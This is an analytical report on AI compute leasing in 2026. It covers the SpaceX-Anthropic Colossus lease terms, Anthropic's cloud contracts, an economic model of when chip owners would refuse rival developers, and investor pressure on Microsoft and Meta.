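SpaceX said in its May prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. About a week later, Musk described the agreement as a 180-day lease that either side could end on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as contradicting the three-year deal that most outlets had reported.

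The two descriptions are compatible. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, said that either side could give 90 days' notice to end the agreement after an initial three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. Musk was probably giving the shortest time the agreement could last, and the prospectus the longest. At the full monthly rate, six months would cost Anthropic $7.5 billion and the whole term about $45 billion. About five-sixths of the headline sum therefore depended on neither side giving notice.

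Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need it back at some point". He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out if that happened. In June he added that the deal might end, or the companies might renew it at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Either side can use its right to give notice to renegotiate the price, the owner if rents rise and the tenant if they fall.

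On May 29, SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the contracts themselves. Companies must file even ordinary business contracts if they are "substantially dependent" on them. SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1 that the company was not dependent on these contracts to that degree. They argued that either side could leave without penalty, and that in a shortage SpaceX could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models.

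SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, because admitting it would have required publishing the contracts. But if its lawyers were right, SpaceX could have taken the chips back without losing much, while Anthropic would have struggled to replace them in 90 days.

### The terms of October 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic amended and extended their agreements several times between May and October. The table compares the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those in Anthropic's October 26 prospectus, as Cape Fear Advisors describes them. The earliest exit dates in the last column also draw on Infobae.

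| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Highest possible total | $43.75–46.25 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End if nobody gives notice | May 2029 | during 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest exit | about early November 2026 | April to June 2027 |

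The new exit dates are approximate because the prospectus gives only the months in which the non-cancellable periods end. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the first agreement could end by early April and the second by the end of May. Infobae puts the dates at late April and late June. The estimates differ by up to a month, depending mostly on whether one counts from the beginning or the end of the stated month.

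Most of the $120.5 billion is still not a firm commitment. Even if Anthropic had paid the full rate from October 2026 and could not leave either agreement before July 2027, it would owe about $28 billion for those nine months, less than a quarter of the maximum.

Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice in August, in the middle of a quarter when Anthropic was so short of capacity that it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. There is no report that it did. SpaceX agreed to supply more capacity, and both companies gave up the right to end the deal until 2027. Anthropic's monthly payment rose, but it was also getting more capacity, so the increase does not prove that SpaceX exploited the shortage to raise its price.

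The amendments postponed the date at which Anthropic could lose this capacity at short notice, but they did not remove the danger.

### What the tenant can threaten

Anthropic can give notice too, and losing its business would hurt SpaceX financially. One customer, which SpaceX calls Customer B, provided 19.5% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5% in the third. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that this customer was Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Customer B's payments are consistent with that report. They averaged about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, between the June and October rates, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering new capacity.

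Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue is likely to rise. SpaceX's other revenue was about $9.5 billion in the third quarter. If that stayed the same while Anthropic paid $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic's share would be nearly half. Finding new tenants for that much capacity within 90 days would be considerably harder than SpaceX's lawyers suggested in June, when the agreement was less than half the size.

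A summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X on November 11, according to Infobae. It suggested that the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027, about the earliest Anthropic could leave. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the contract to continue.

A week later, Musk told an audience at the New York Times DealBook Summit that Anthropic most probably wanted another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. That is nearly three times the computing power Anthropic expected to have from all its suppliers in 2026, and SpaceX had only 1.7 gigawatts in operation at the end of September. Anthropic has announced no such order, and Musk gave no price or delivery dates. As the head of a listed company, he also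 benefits when investors believe that its largest customer wants more.

Later in November, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It also reported that SpaceX was looking for a new tenant for them and had cut rents for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips, a newer generation, by 20–35%. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, repeats these claims from another outlet that cited SemiAnalysis, and none of the companies had commented. The claims also do not quite fit the filed terms, under which the agreements continue into 2029 unless someone gives notice, though the H200s may be under a separate, shorter lease.

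If the report is accurate, Anthropic had real bargaining power, because it could return chips it no longer wanted and SpaceX had to look for another customer while it was lowering some of its prices. The price cuts are weaker evidence of that power, because they brought smaller customers closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google were already paying. SpaceX also planned to install newer chips in 2027, which gave it another reason to rent out its older ones quickly.

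Musk and SemiAnalysis could both be right. The H200s would be about 15% of the roughly 325,000 chips that the agreements covered in June, and a developer may well give up ageing chips while seeking many more new ones. Anthropic would then be in a strong position to bargain over the H200s but a weaker one over the newest chips, which SpaceX could use for Grok or rent to others.

### Contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

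Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies are much harder to end. Its commitment to Google runs until July 2033 and its commitment to Amazon until April 2036. According to CNA, if Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum with either company, it must pay the difference. Its commitment to Microsoft runs from November 2026 to May 2033 and cannot be cancelled unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

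These terms mainly describe what Anthropic owes. The exception in the Microsoft contract releases Anthropic if Microsoft fails to perform, but outsiders cannot learn from it when Microsoft may reduce or delay supply. The Broadcom leases bind both sides. A supplier that had promised specific chips for seven years could not lawfully take them back at will, while one that had promised only to accept $45 billion of orders would have much more freedom.

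Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers are also far firmer than its customers' obligations to Anthropic. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, while its compute commitments for the year to September 2027 alone were $70.7 billion. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Anthropic might have to ask its suppliers to reduce or postpone its payments. The suppliers could demand something in return, such as a larger share of its sales or a promise to use their chips.

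The cloud companies can also affect what Anthropic pays without changing the price of compute. They kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales through their stores in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reported that Anthropic's fees to sales partners then rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If the three cloud companies received all of that increase, they kept at least 35 cents of every dollar, but their share may be lower because the fees also cover other partners.

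Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its suppliers might use their position against it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its investors, customers and distributors, and they could favour their own AI models. Reuters reports that Anthropic thinks their knowledge of its prices and commercial terms could influence how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they try to sell its products. Anthropic also said its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its compute.

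Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that any supplier has done this. But long contracts cannot remove the danger it describes. Google could honour its agreement with Anthropic until 2033 and still give its own researchers first choice of each new generation of chips.

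## What it costs an owner to refuse a developer

An owner that has no contract with a developer, or whose contract is about to expire, can usually refuse the developer without breaking any agreement. If the owner has its own AI product, it gains some of the customers the developer can no longer serve. It loses the difference between the rent the developer would pay and what the owner could earn from the chips otherwise. Refusing makes commercial sense only if the gain is larger than the loss.

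### A model of refusal

Suppose an owner could rent Q chip-hours a month to a developer at a price of r per chip-hour (one chip running for one hour). If the owner refuses, it puts the chips to their next-best use, which might be renting them to another tenant or running its own research. If that use is worth u per chip-hour, refusing costs the owner (r − u)Q a month.

The gain depends on how badly the refusal hurts the developer and where its customers go. Let L be the profit the developer would lose each month if it replaced none of the chips. If it replaces a share s of them, it loses (1 − s)L. Some of its customers turn to the owner's product, and d is the owner's profit from them as a share of what the developer lost. Refusal pays if

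d(1 − s)L > (r − u)Q.

The table shows three cases with invented figures. The owner has 100,000 chips, which supply 73 million chip-hours in an average month of 730 hours. The developer would lose $300 million a month if it could replace none of the chips. In the shortage, the next tenant would bring the owner 5% less than the developer, either because it offers a lower rent or because moving in would take 18 days of a one-year contract. In the glut, most of the chips would stand idle if the developer left.

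| | Shortage, strong laboratory | Shortage, weak laboratory | Glut, strong laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour (r) | $5.00 | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Value of next-best use (u) | $4.75 | $4.75 | $0.50 |
| Share the developer replaces (s) | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Share of lost profit the owner gains (d) | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Monthly gain from refusing | $24 million | $5 million | $3 million |
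| Monthly cost of refusing | $18 million | $18 million | $183 million |
| Result | +$6 million | −$13 million | −$180 million |

In the shortage, the owner with a strong laboratory gains slightly by refusing, because refusing is profitable once d is above 7.6%. The owner with a weak laboratory loses $13 million a month, less than 4% of the $365 million rent. It could afford to refuse a developer that its chief executive dislikes or that it thinks is reckless.

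In the glut, an owner that refused the developer would give up $183 million and gain only $30 million, even if it captured all the profit the developer lost. The developer would lose little, since it could replace nine-tenths of the chips elsewhere.

The owner still needs income during a shortage, but it can get it from another tenant. Leaving the chips idle would cost it $365 million a month, while replacing one tenant with another costs $18 million. The owner is therefore under about twenty times as much pressure to rent to someone as to rent to this particular developer.

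### Rents in the SpaceX contracts

Large AI tenants rarely publish their rents, but SpaceX disclosed two of them before it sold shares to the public. Its agreement with Google, signed on June 5, 2026, runs from October 2026 to June 2029 at the full monthly fee, as Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reported. Google's rent per chip-hour is

$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.50.

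Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.30.

Google's rate is more than twice Anthropic's, probably because Google is getting better chips. Alderson, a technology blogger, guesses that Google is renting Nvidia's newer GB200s, while Anthropic's chips are mostly older H100s and H200s. Anthropic's contract also included some newer chips, since Colossus 1 holds only about 220,000 of the 325,000 chips in the contract. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for the other 105,000, it paid only about $2.30 per chip-hour for Colossus 1. The contract sets a single fee, so outsiders can't check this.

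Google's price may not be a pure market price, because Google owns part of SpaceX. Robonomics (2026), in *SpaceX*, repeats a report that the stake is around 6%. At a valuation of $2 trillion, it would be worth $120 billion, so a 1% rise in SpaceX's value would earn Google $1.2 billion, more than a month's rent. Google therefore had a motive to sign an impressive contract a week before the share sale.

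Google took little risk in signing, however, because it can leave on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google could be bound to pay at most about $5.5 billion of the $30.4 billion total. If SpaceX failed to deliver all the chips by the end of September, Google could, after a month's grace, cancel the contract or keep fewer chips for a proportionally smaller fee. That last term suggests that the two companies also thought of the fee as a price per chip.

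Google presumably expects to earn at least the $11.50 it pays SpaceX for each chip-hour, through its own products or its cloud customers. If a developer offered Google $9 for similar chips, Google would lose nothing by refusing, since it could use those chips itself and rent fewer from SpaceX. This reasoning applies only to extra Nvidia capacity. Google may value its own TPUs quite differently, and it has already promised many of them to Anthropic.

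### Why idle chips are expensive

An owner pays almost all the cost of a chip before it does any work, so switching it off saves very little. Alderson estimates that 300 megawatts of grid electricity in Tennessee would cost about $160 million a year. Fuel for SpaceX's on-site turbines would cost only about $90 million. He concludes that power is about 1% of the $15 billion a year in rent that Anthropic agreed in the spring to pay. The share is probably nearer 2%, because the $15 billion also covered chips in Colossus 2, which use power beyond the 300 megawatts. On either figure, an owner that leaves its chips idle loses at least 98% of the rent, even after saving on power.

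The owner can't store unused chip hours and sell them later. A chip also has a limited commercial life, because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Nvidia contends that its older chips stay useful for longer than buyers had assumed, for example in inference. If so, a chip left idle for three months loses little of its later value, but the owner still loses three months' rent.

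Anthropic and Google together were to pay SpaceX about $2.17 billion a month in rent, Constantin calculated. Alderson puts the cost of building SpaceX's AI data centres at around $40 billion, which the rent would cover in about 18 months, before running costs and depreciation. If SpaceX had left the same chips idle for three months, it would have lost about $6.5 billion in rent, or a sixth of what it had spent on the sites.

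SpaceX also needed the money. Its AI business had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). At the full June rate, Anthropic's payments would total $3.75 billion a quarter. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has since warned SpaceX's engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips, because tenants were paying billions for the same capacity.

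Refusing a developer costs less if the owner has not yet built the data centre, because the owner may also avoid the cost of building it. Cape Fear Advisors thought that the chips for Google were probably new capacity, about a fifth of a gigawatt, which SpaceX had to finish in under four months. SpaceX's AI business had spent roughly $20 billion on its first gigawatt or so, and at that rate a fifth of a gigawatt would cost around $4 billion. Google's minimum payments of up to $5.5 billion would cover that. If Alderson's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt is more accurate, Google's share would cost about $8 billion, and to recover it SpaceX would need Google to stay longer than it had to, or another tenant.

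### How easily an owner can find another tenant

SpaceX's lawyers wrote in a June 1 letter to the SEC, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". In the model's terms, they were claiming that u was close to r.

The lawyers had a reason to exaggerate, but they were probably not trying to frighten Anthropic. The SEC kept the correspondence confidential until July 13, a month after SpaceX's shares began trading, according to *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026).

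Some investors were assuming the opposite. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) warned that, without Anthropic, the AI division's annual revenue would fall back to about $3 billion. That would be true only if nobody else rented the chips, meaning u was close to zero.

Events in June mostly supported the lawyers. Google signed its contract four days after the letter. Reflection AI, a developer of open-source models that investors had recently valued at $25 billion, also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX that month, RTTNews reported. But if Google was renting newer chips, its contract is weak evidence of demand for the older ones in Colossus 1, which were poorly suited to training. Only a company with a great deal of inference to run could have replaced Anthropic there.

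Owners can also be selective with smaller developers. SemiAnalysis reports that most neoclouds prefer large customers that sign for five years, partly because the contracts lenders finance are usually of this kind and backed by a guarantor. Even startups with plenty of cash may have to rent fewer chips than they need or accept a different type. Neoclouds have no competing models to protect, so they simply choose the customers most likely to pay, and in a shortage they can do so without leaving chips idle.

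Larger tenants are harder to replace. An owner may have customers waiting for its first 10,000 vacant chips but none for the last 100,000, so u should be the average value of all the chips the developer would have used. Musk has said he would be surprised if SpaceX brought less than 13 gigawatts of compute online by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK. If Anthropic took the extra 10 gigawatts he says it wants, it would occupy more than three-quarters of that total. SpaceX could hardly assume that someone else would fill the space if it refused to renew such a contract.

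An order of that size would probably require much lower rents. Google is paying $920 million a month for about a fifth of a gigawatt, so 10 gigawatts at the same rate would cost more than $550 billion a year. Anthropic's published commitments to all its suppliers total $900.9 billion and run until 2045. If owners build as much as they plan and developers can't pay 2026 rents, the market could move from the first column of the table towards the third.

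### Charging more instead of refusing

Even when an owner would profit from refusing a developer, it can usually make more money by raising the rent. In the first column of the table, the owner gains $6 million a month by refusing, while the developer loses $240 million. Charging another 10 cents per chip-hour would bring the owner an extra $7.3 million a month, which is more than it gains by refusing. The developer would be better off paying up to about $3.30 more per chip-hour than losing the chips.

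Economists of the Chicago school made a similar argument about monopolies. Suppose one company owned all the world's AI chips, customers paid $10 for an hour of a chip's work, and a developer had other costs of $2 an hour. The owner could charge the developer $8. If it refused and did the same work itself at the same cost, it would also make $8, so it would gain nothing. If customers would pay $12 for the developer's better model, the owner could charge $10 and would lose $2 an hour by refusing.

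This argument assumes that the owner can collect everything the developer can afford to pay. But the owner may not know how much that is, or may have agreed on a price years earlier. A startup might also be worth supplying in the long run but unable to afford a higher rent now.

Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole describe another exception in *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007). A monopolist that sells to several competing firms can't easily convince each of them that it will limit supply to the others. The firms expect to compete away their profits, so they won't pay a high price. By supplying only its own subsidiary, the monopolist can keep output down and prices up. During a shortage, an owner of computing capacity has less trouble convincing a developer, because the developer can see that the owner has few chips left to rent to anyone else.

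The argument is also weaker if the developer will not stay dependent on the owner. Anthropic has used its revenue and the promise of future revenue to lease chips directly, and OpenAI has designed its own chip. An owner might accept a loss today to stop a developer from becoming independent, but it would have to be confident that no other owner would supply the developer in the meantime.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit by making its competitors' inputs more expensive, without driving them out of business. It can profit straight away because its rivals have to charge more or produce less, whereas a company that tries to ruin a rival by selling below cost has to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

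An owner with its own AI model can take customers from a rival developer without refusing it, by charging it more for chips. If the owner raised the rent on 100,000 chips by $1 per chip-hour, a developer that stayed would pay it another $73 million a month. The developer might then raise its prices or tighten its usage limits, and some of its customers would switch to the owner's model. Delivering chips late or supplying worse ones can have a similar effect on customers, but the owner would not collect the extra rent. If owners are using their power over rivals, they are more likely to be raising prices or delaying deliveries than refusing outright.

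The developer's other options limit how much an owner can charge. If another supplier has equivalent chips at $5.50, a developer paying $5 will not accept a $1 increase unless switching would be very expensive. Anthropic's ability to use several kinds of chip therefore protects it from high rents as well as from refusal.

### Competition between developers

The owner's gain from refusing also depends on how many developers are left to compete for the refused developer's customers. If eleven equally attractive developers, including the owner, were selling similar models, the owner could expect to pick up about a tenth of the business that any one of the others lost. If there were only three, it could expect about half. In the first column of the table, a d of 50% would raise the gain from $24 million a month to $120 million, far more than the $18 million cost.

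Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the company with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. They expect fiercer competition among less capable models. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra consider the risk that the market could tip towards one leader and the effects of combining computing and model development in one company.

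If they are right about tipping, one month's lost profit understates the damage from a refusal. A developer that loses customers for six months has less money for its next training run. Its next model may then be worse, and the developer may lose more customers. An owner that expected this would put a higher value on L and might accept a higher cost to cause it.

But the number of capable developers has been growing, and customers can change models more easily than developers can change data centres. A customer that leaves Claude might choose ChatGPT, Gemini or a free model rather than anything the refusing owner sells. SpaceX would gain especially little from customers leaving Claude, because Grok has so few users. It resembles the owner in the second column, which could afford to refuse but would not profit from it.

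### Owners that hold shares in their tenants

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they would bear part of any loss they caused it. If an owner holds a share e of the developer, refusal pays only if

(d − e)(1 − s)L > (r − u)Q.

An owner that refuses a developer might pick up 10% of the profit the developer loses. If the owner also holds 10% of the developer's shares, its loss on those shares cancels the gain. If it holds more, it loses money overall, even if it can rent the chips to someone else at the same price. Google and Amazon therefore have a financial reason to keep supplying Anthropic that SpaceX does not appear to have.

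Google also financially backs some of Anthropic's other capacity. Five companies have issued about $15.2 billion of loans to build data centres that Fluidstack will use to supply Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Google will provide conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying rent. If Google damaged Anthropic so badly that Anthropic could not pay Fluidstack, Google might have to cover part of the loss.

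An owner's shares in a developer protect the developer less than the formula suggests. The owner can sell them before it refuses, which is easier once they trade on a stock exchange. It may also value its own laboratory's long-term position more than the investment. Or it may want the developer to grow while making sure that the developer still depends on its computing capacity.

Shares in one developer can also give an owner a reason to refuse another. Suppose Google turned away a competitor of Anthropic, and 20% of the competitor's lost profit went to Google's own products and 30% to Anthropic. If Google held 10% of Anthropic, it would gain another 3% of the lost profit through its shares, raising its d from 20% to 23%. The effect is small in this example, but it grows with the size of the holding. Developers with no large owner among their shareholders have more reason to worry about this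 than Anthropic does.

### When another owner will rent

An owner that refuses a developer bears the whole cost, but all of the developer's competitors share the benefit. In the first column of the table, if a second owner supplied enough chips to raise the share replaced from 20% to 80%, the first owner's gain would fall from $24 million a month to $6 million, while its cost would stay at $18 million. Each owner with a laboratory might like the developer to run short of capacity but would prefer another owner to give up the rent. Owners could solve this by agreeing to refuse together, but antitrust law restricts such agreements.

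Neoclouds are especially likely to supply a developer that other owners refuse. A company with no AI model has a d of zero, so it gains nothing from a developer's difficulties unless it owns shares in a competitor. An owner that does have a model may still have a reason to help a rival. Alderson suggests that Musk, who was in a legal battle with OpenAI, may have supplied Anthropic partly to put pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic had also approached Meta, which declined for the time being, so SpaceX may have supplied capacity that Anthropic could not get from Meta.

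Owners willing to supply a refused developer can help only if they have chips available. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of computing commitments that are conditional or that it or a supplier can end. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that only $4.3 billion of this falls due by the end of September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would lose SpaceX's chips months before most of that other capacity arrived. If Anthropic again filled the gap with expensive short-term compute, the higher costs would hurt Anthropic but bring SpaceX no new customers, so they would not increase SpaceX's gain from refusing.

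### When chips are worth more inside the company

So far, the next-best use has been worth a little less than the developer's rent. It could be worth much more if AI systems became able to do most of the work of AI research. If an owner pays its researchers $300 an hour, and an AI system needs ten chip-hours to do an hour of a researcher's work, each chip-hour would replace $30 of labour. Google is paying SpaceX $11.50 per chip-hour. At that price, the owner would lose money by renting to anyone, and (r − u) would be negative, so it would have a reason to refuse every tenant even if it gained none of their customers.

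However, tenants could also use the chips for automated research. If a chip-hour of research is worth $30 to Google, it may be worth as much to Anthropic or OpenAI, and they would raise their offers. Automated research would then push up rents for everyone without giving owners a reason to stop renting. The developers most at risk of losing access to chips would be those that could not borrow enough to pay the higher rents.

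An owner's chips might still be worth more to it than any tenant would pay if its AI systems were better at research than the tenants' systems. The owner might also value its lead more than any rent. Renting chips to a competitor means giving up their use and helping the competitor catch up, so the owner would need payment for both. Davidson and colleagues think automated research could let one project pull far ahead. If an owner's project did so, and stood to gain most of the future market or great political power, a competitor might be unable to offer enough.

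The first chips an owner takes back would also be worth more to it than the last, because some experiments take time however many chips are available. If the owner's best use of a chip-hour is worth $30, its thousandth-best use is worth $5, and the rental price is somewhere in between, it will keep some of its capacity and rent out the rest. Developers would probably first be offered less of the owner's newest capacity, and a complete refusal would come later, if at all.

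An owner that stops renting also has to pay for its chips from other income. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have profitable businesses that could support years of internal research. A neocloud that borrowed to buy its chips has to keep earning rent to repay its lenders. SpaceX's satellite business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, but its AI division lost $6.4 billion.

SpaceX's recent decisions suggest that it does not yet value its own research above rent, at least for much of its capacity. Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities, according to Udinmwen, and has sidelined some internal projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine. But SpaceX still uses some of its capacity itself. Its May prospectus, which Willison quotes, offered outsiders only "select compute capacity" while the company trained Grok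 5 at Colossus 2. Robonomics estimated in June that Google and Anthropic were renting about 205,000 of the 550,000 chips there, or 37%. That left most of the site, SpaceX's newest, for its own work or for other tenants.

The evidence would be clearer if an owner refused to renew a lease while rents were rising and then used the chips for its own research. If the owner left the chips idle or leased them to a lower-paying tenant, that would suggest a different motive, such as rivalry with the developer or distrust of it.

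## How far investors can push an owner to rent

When an owner refuses a profitable tenant, its shareholders lose the profit. Managers can ignore shareholders who object if the company does not need new money and the objectors lack the votes to replace anyone. Investors who get their way usually want the computing capacity to earn income, whichever developer rents it.

### How the pressure works

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, minus its capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported $32.79 billion in cash from operations and $34.91 billion in capital spending, so its free cash flow was −$2.12 billion. This was its first quarterly deficit since it went public in 2012, according to Mint's *Meta eyes global expansion for its $145 billion AI push* (2026). A company in this position has to use its savings, borrow or sell new shares.

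An owner can improve its free cash flow quickly by renting out chips it has already bought, because tenants start paying as soon as they start using them. Its own new AI product may take years to earn as much, if it ever does. Investors who worry about cash therefore tend to prefer that the owner rent out its chips.

A fall in the share price takes no money from the company. If a company worth $1 trillion wants to raise $50 billion, it has to issue new shares equal to 5% of the existing ones. After a 10% fall it has to issue 5.6%, which would hardly change its plans. The fall may affect the managers more, because they own shares and their staff expect part of their pay in shares. If it goes on long enough, the directors may look for a new chief executive.

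Lenders apply pressure through the interest rate. Meta issued $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026, as Roytburg reported in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed* (2026). An extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost about $250 million a year, roughly 1% of what Meta's operations normally earn in a quarter. But Meta may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to a company filing described in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). An extra point on $300 billion would cost $3 billion a year.

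Lenders had begun to worry by then. The day after Meta's third-quarter results, the price of insuring its debt against default reached a record, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Set To Record Worst Day In Nearly Three Months*.

### Microsoft's order of priority

Microsoft has explained more openly than other owners how it divides scarce chips. On its January 28, 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said the company first supplied its own AI assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then research and product development, and gave the remainder to customers of Azure, its cloud business (Microsoft, 2026). Azure had grown 39% in a year, and Hood said the figure would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

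Chief executive Satya Nadella defended the choice on the same call, saying that Microsoft did not want to maximise just one of its businesses and that Copilot customers were as important as Azure customers. In October 2025 he had said more bluntly that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models. He said he felt better the day after each time the company turned down some business, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

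Microsoft's shares fell about 10% on January 29, their steepest one-day fall since March 2020, and the company lost $357 billion of market value (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020*, 2026). The fall alone doesn't show that investors were punishing Microsoft for keeping chips from tenants.

The sums involved suggest otherwise. Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, up 41%, which means it had averaged about $18 billion a quarter the year before and each percentage point of growth was worth about $180 million a quarter. Hood did not say how far above 40% Azure's growth would have been, but even if Microsoft had given up $1 billion of rent every quarter for ten years, the total would be $40 billion.

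The order of events also counts against this explanation. The first analyst to ask a question on the call said the shares were already down in after-hours trading, and Hood gave her figure in reply. Her priorities were not new, since Converge Digest had reported after the October 2025 results that scarce capacity was going first to Copilot, GitHub and security products. The shares were down only about 5% that evening, though, so her answer may still have made the fall worse.

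Investors had several other reasons to sell. Microsoft's forecast for its personal-computing business was more than $1 billion below what analysts expected. Capital spending was $37.5 billion against a forecast of $34.3 billion, and the gross margin was the narrowest in three years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026). Reports differed on whether Azure had disappointed. Its growth just missed the average forecast of 39.4% cited by Tech Newsday but beat the 38% cited by SiliconANGLE.

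Analysts at the bank UBS objected to the allocation itself, writing that use of Copilot had not grown much and that Microsoft needed to "prove" such investments were good. Analysts at Bernstein, a research firm, replied in effect that managers were right to put the company's long-term position ahead of the next few quarters. Both were arguing about how much the chips were worth inside Microsoft, and if UBS was right, Microsoft was overestimating that value. The value of chips to their owner also determines whether the owner can afford to refuse a tenant.

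Other investors worried that Microsoft was renting too much to one developer. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of business that Microsoft had under contract but had not yet delivered. One analyst told SiliconANGLE that much of Microsoft's eventual payback depended on OpenAI money that was "mostly hypothetical at this point". These investors were pushing Microsoft away from its largest AI tenant, and they might have welcomed a refusal to rent to OpenAI if the capacity had gone to banks and manufacturers instead.

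### Whether Microsoft changed course

Azure's growth rose to 43% in the quarter to June and 48% in the quarter to September, and Microsoft forecast 49–50% for the following quarter (Martin, *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, 2026). Azure evidently got more capacity, but this could be because Microsoft had more in total or because it gave Azure a larger share of what it had.

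Hood attributed the June figure to the first of these. On the July call (Microsoft, 2026), she credited a faster process for bringing new chips into service and engineers who got more work out of existing ones. Azure sold the extra capacity within the quarter. Microsoft had also added about a gigawatt of capacity in three months, but demand still exceeded supply.

Microsoft's own products kept growing too. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot rose from 15 million in January to more than 30 million in July. The company said it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot systems since the start of the year, so each chip could do four times as much work. Twice as many users would then need half as many chips, or about the same number if each user made twice as many requests. The Copilots could therefore have kept first priority for chips without taking many from Azure.

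Microsoft does not publish how it divides computing capacity between Azure and other uses, so outsiders can't rule out an unannounced shift towards Azure. But in July the company was still increasing its spending on computing capacity for research, and it had announced more than a dozen new models of its own. Its shares rose 36% between the July and October results, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*. Investors seem to have been content once Azure grew faster, whether or not it had been given higher priority for capacity.

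Much of Microsoft's capacity was already committed to customers, so neither investors nor Microsoft's own researchers could easily claim it back. Hood said in January that the company's contracts for AI chips, including those with some of its largest customers, covered the chips' whole useful life. Investor pressure therefore mainly affects chips that the owner has not yet promised to anyone.

### Meta's rental plans

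Meta had no cloud business, so investors could not see its AI spending bring in rent. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta would use any spare compute to improve its advertising and apps. By July 2026 its shares had fallen 14% for the year, while those of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon had risen. In *Meta money grab is a plea to investors*, Hoffman (2026) attributed the difference to the two companies' growing cloud revenue.

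By late May, Zuckerberg had become more open to renting out computing capacity. When a shareholder asked him about a cloud service, he said that Meta had a use for all its compute but that renting was an option if it had overbuilt, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*. On July 1, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Meta planned to rent out spare capacity. Its shares rose 8.8% that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026).

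Anthropic soon tried to rent computing capacity. Constantin (2026) reported the discussions on July 17 in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also spoke by phone with Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta. According to an October Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, Meta debated whether to supply Anthropic and decided against it for the time being.

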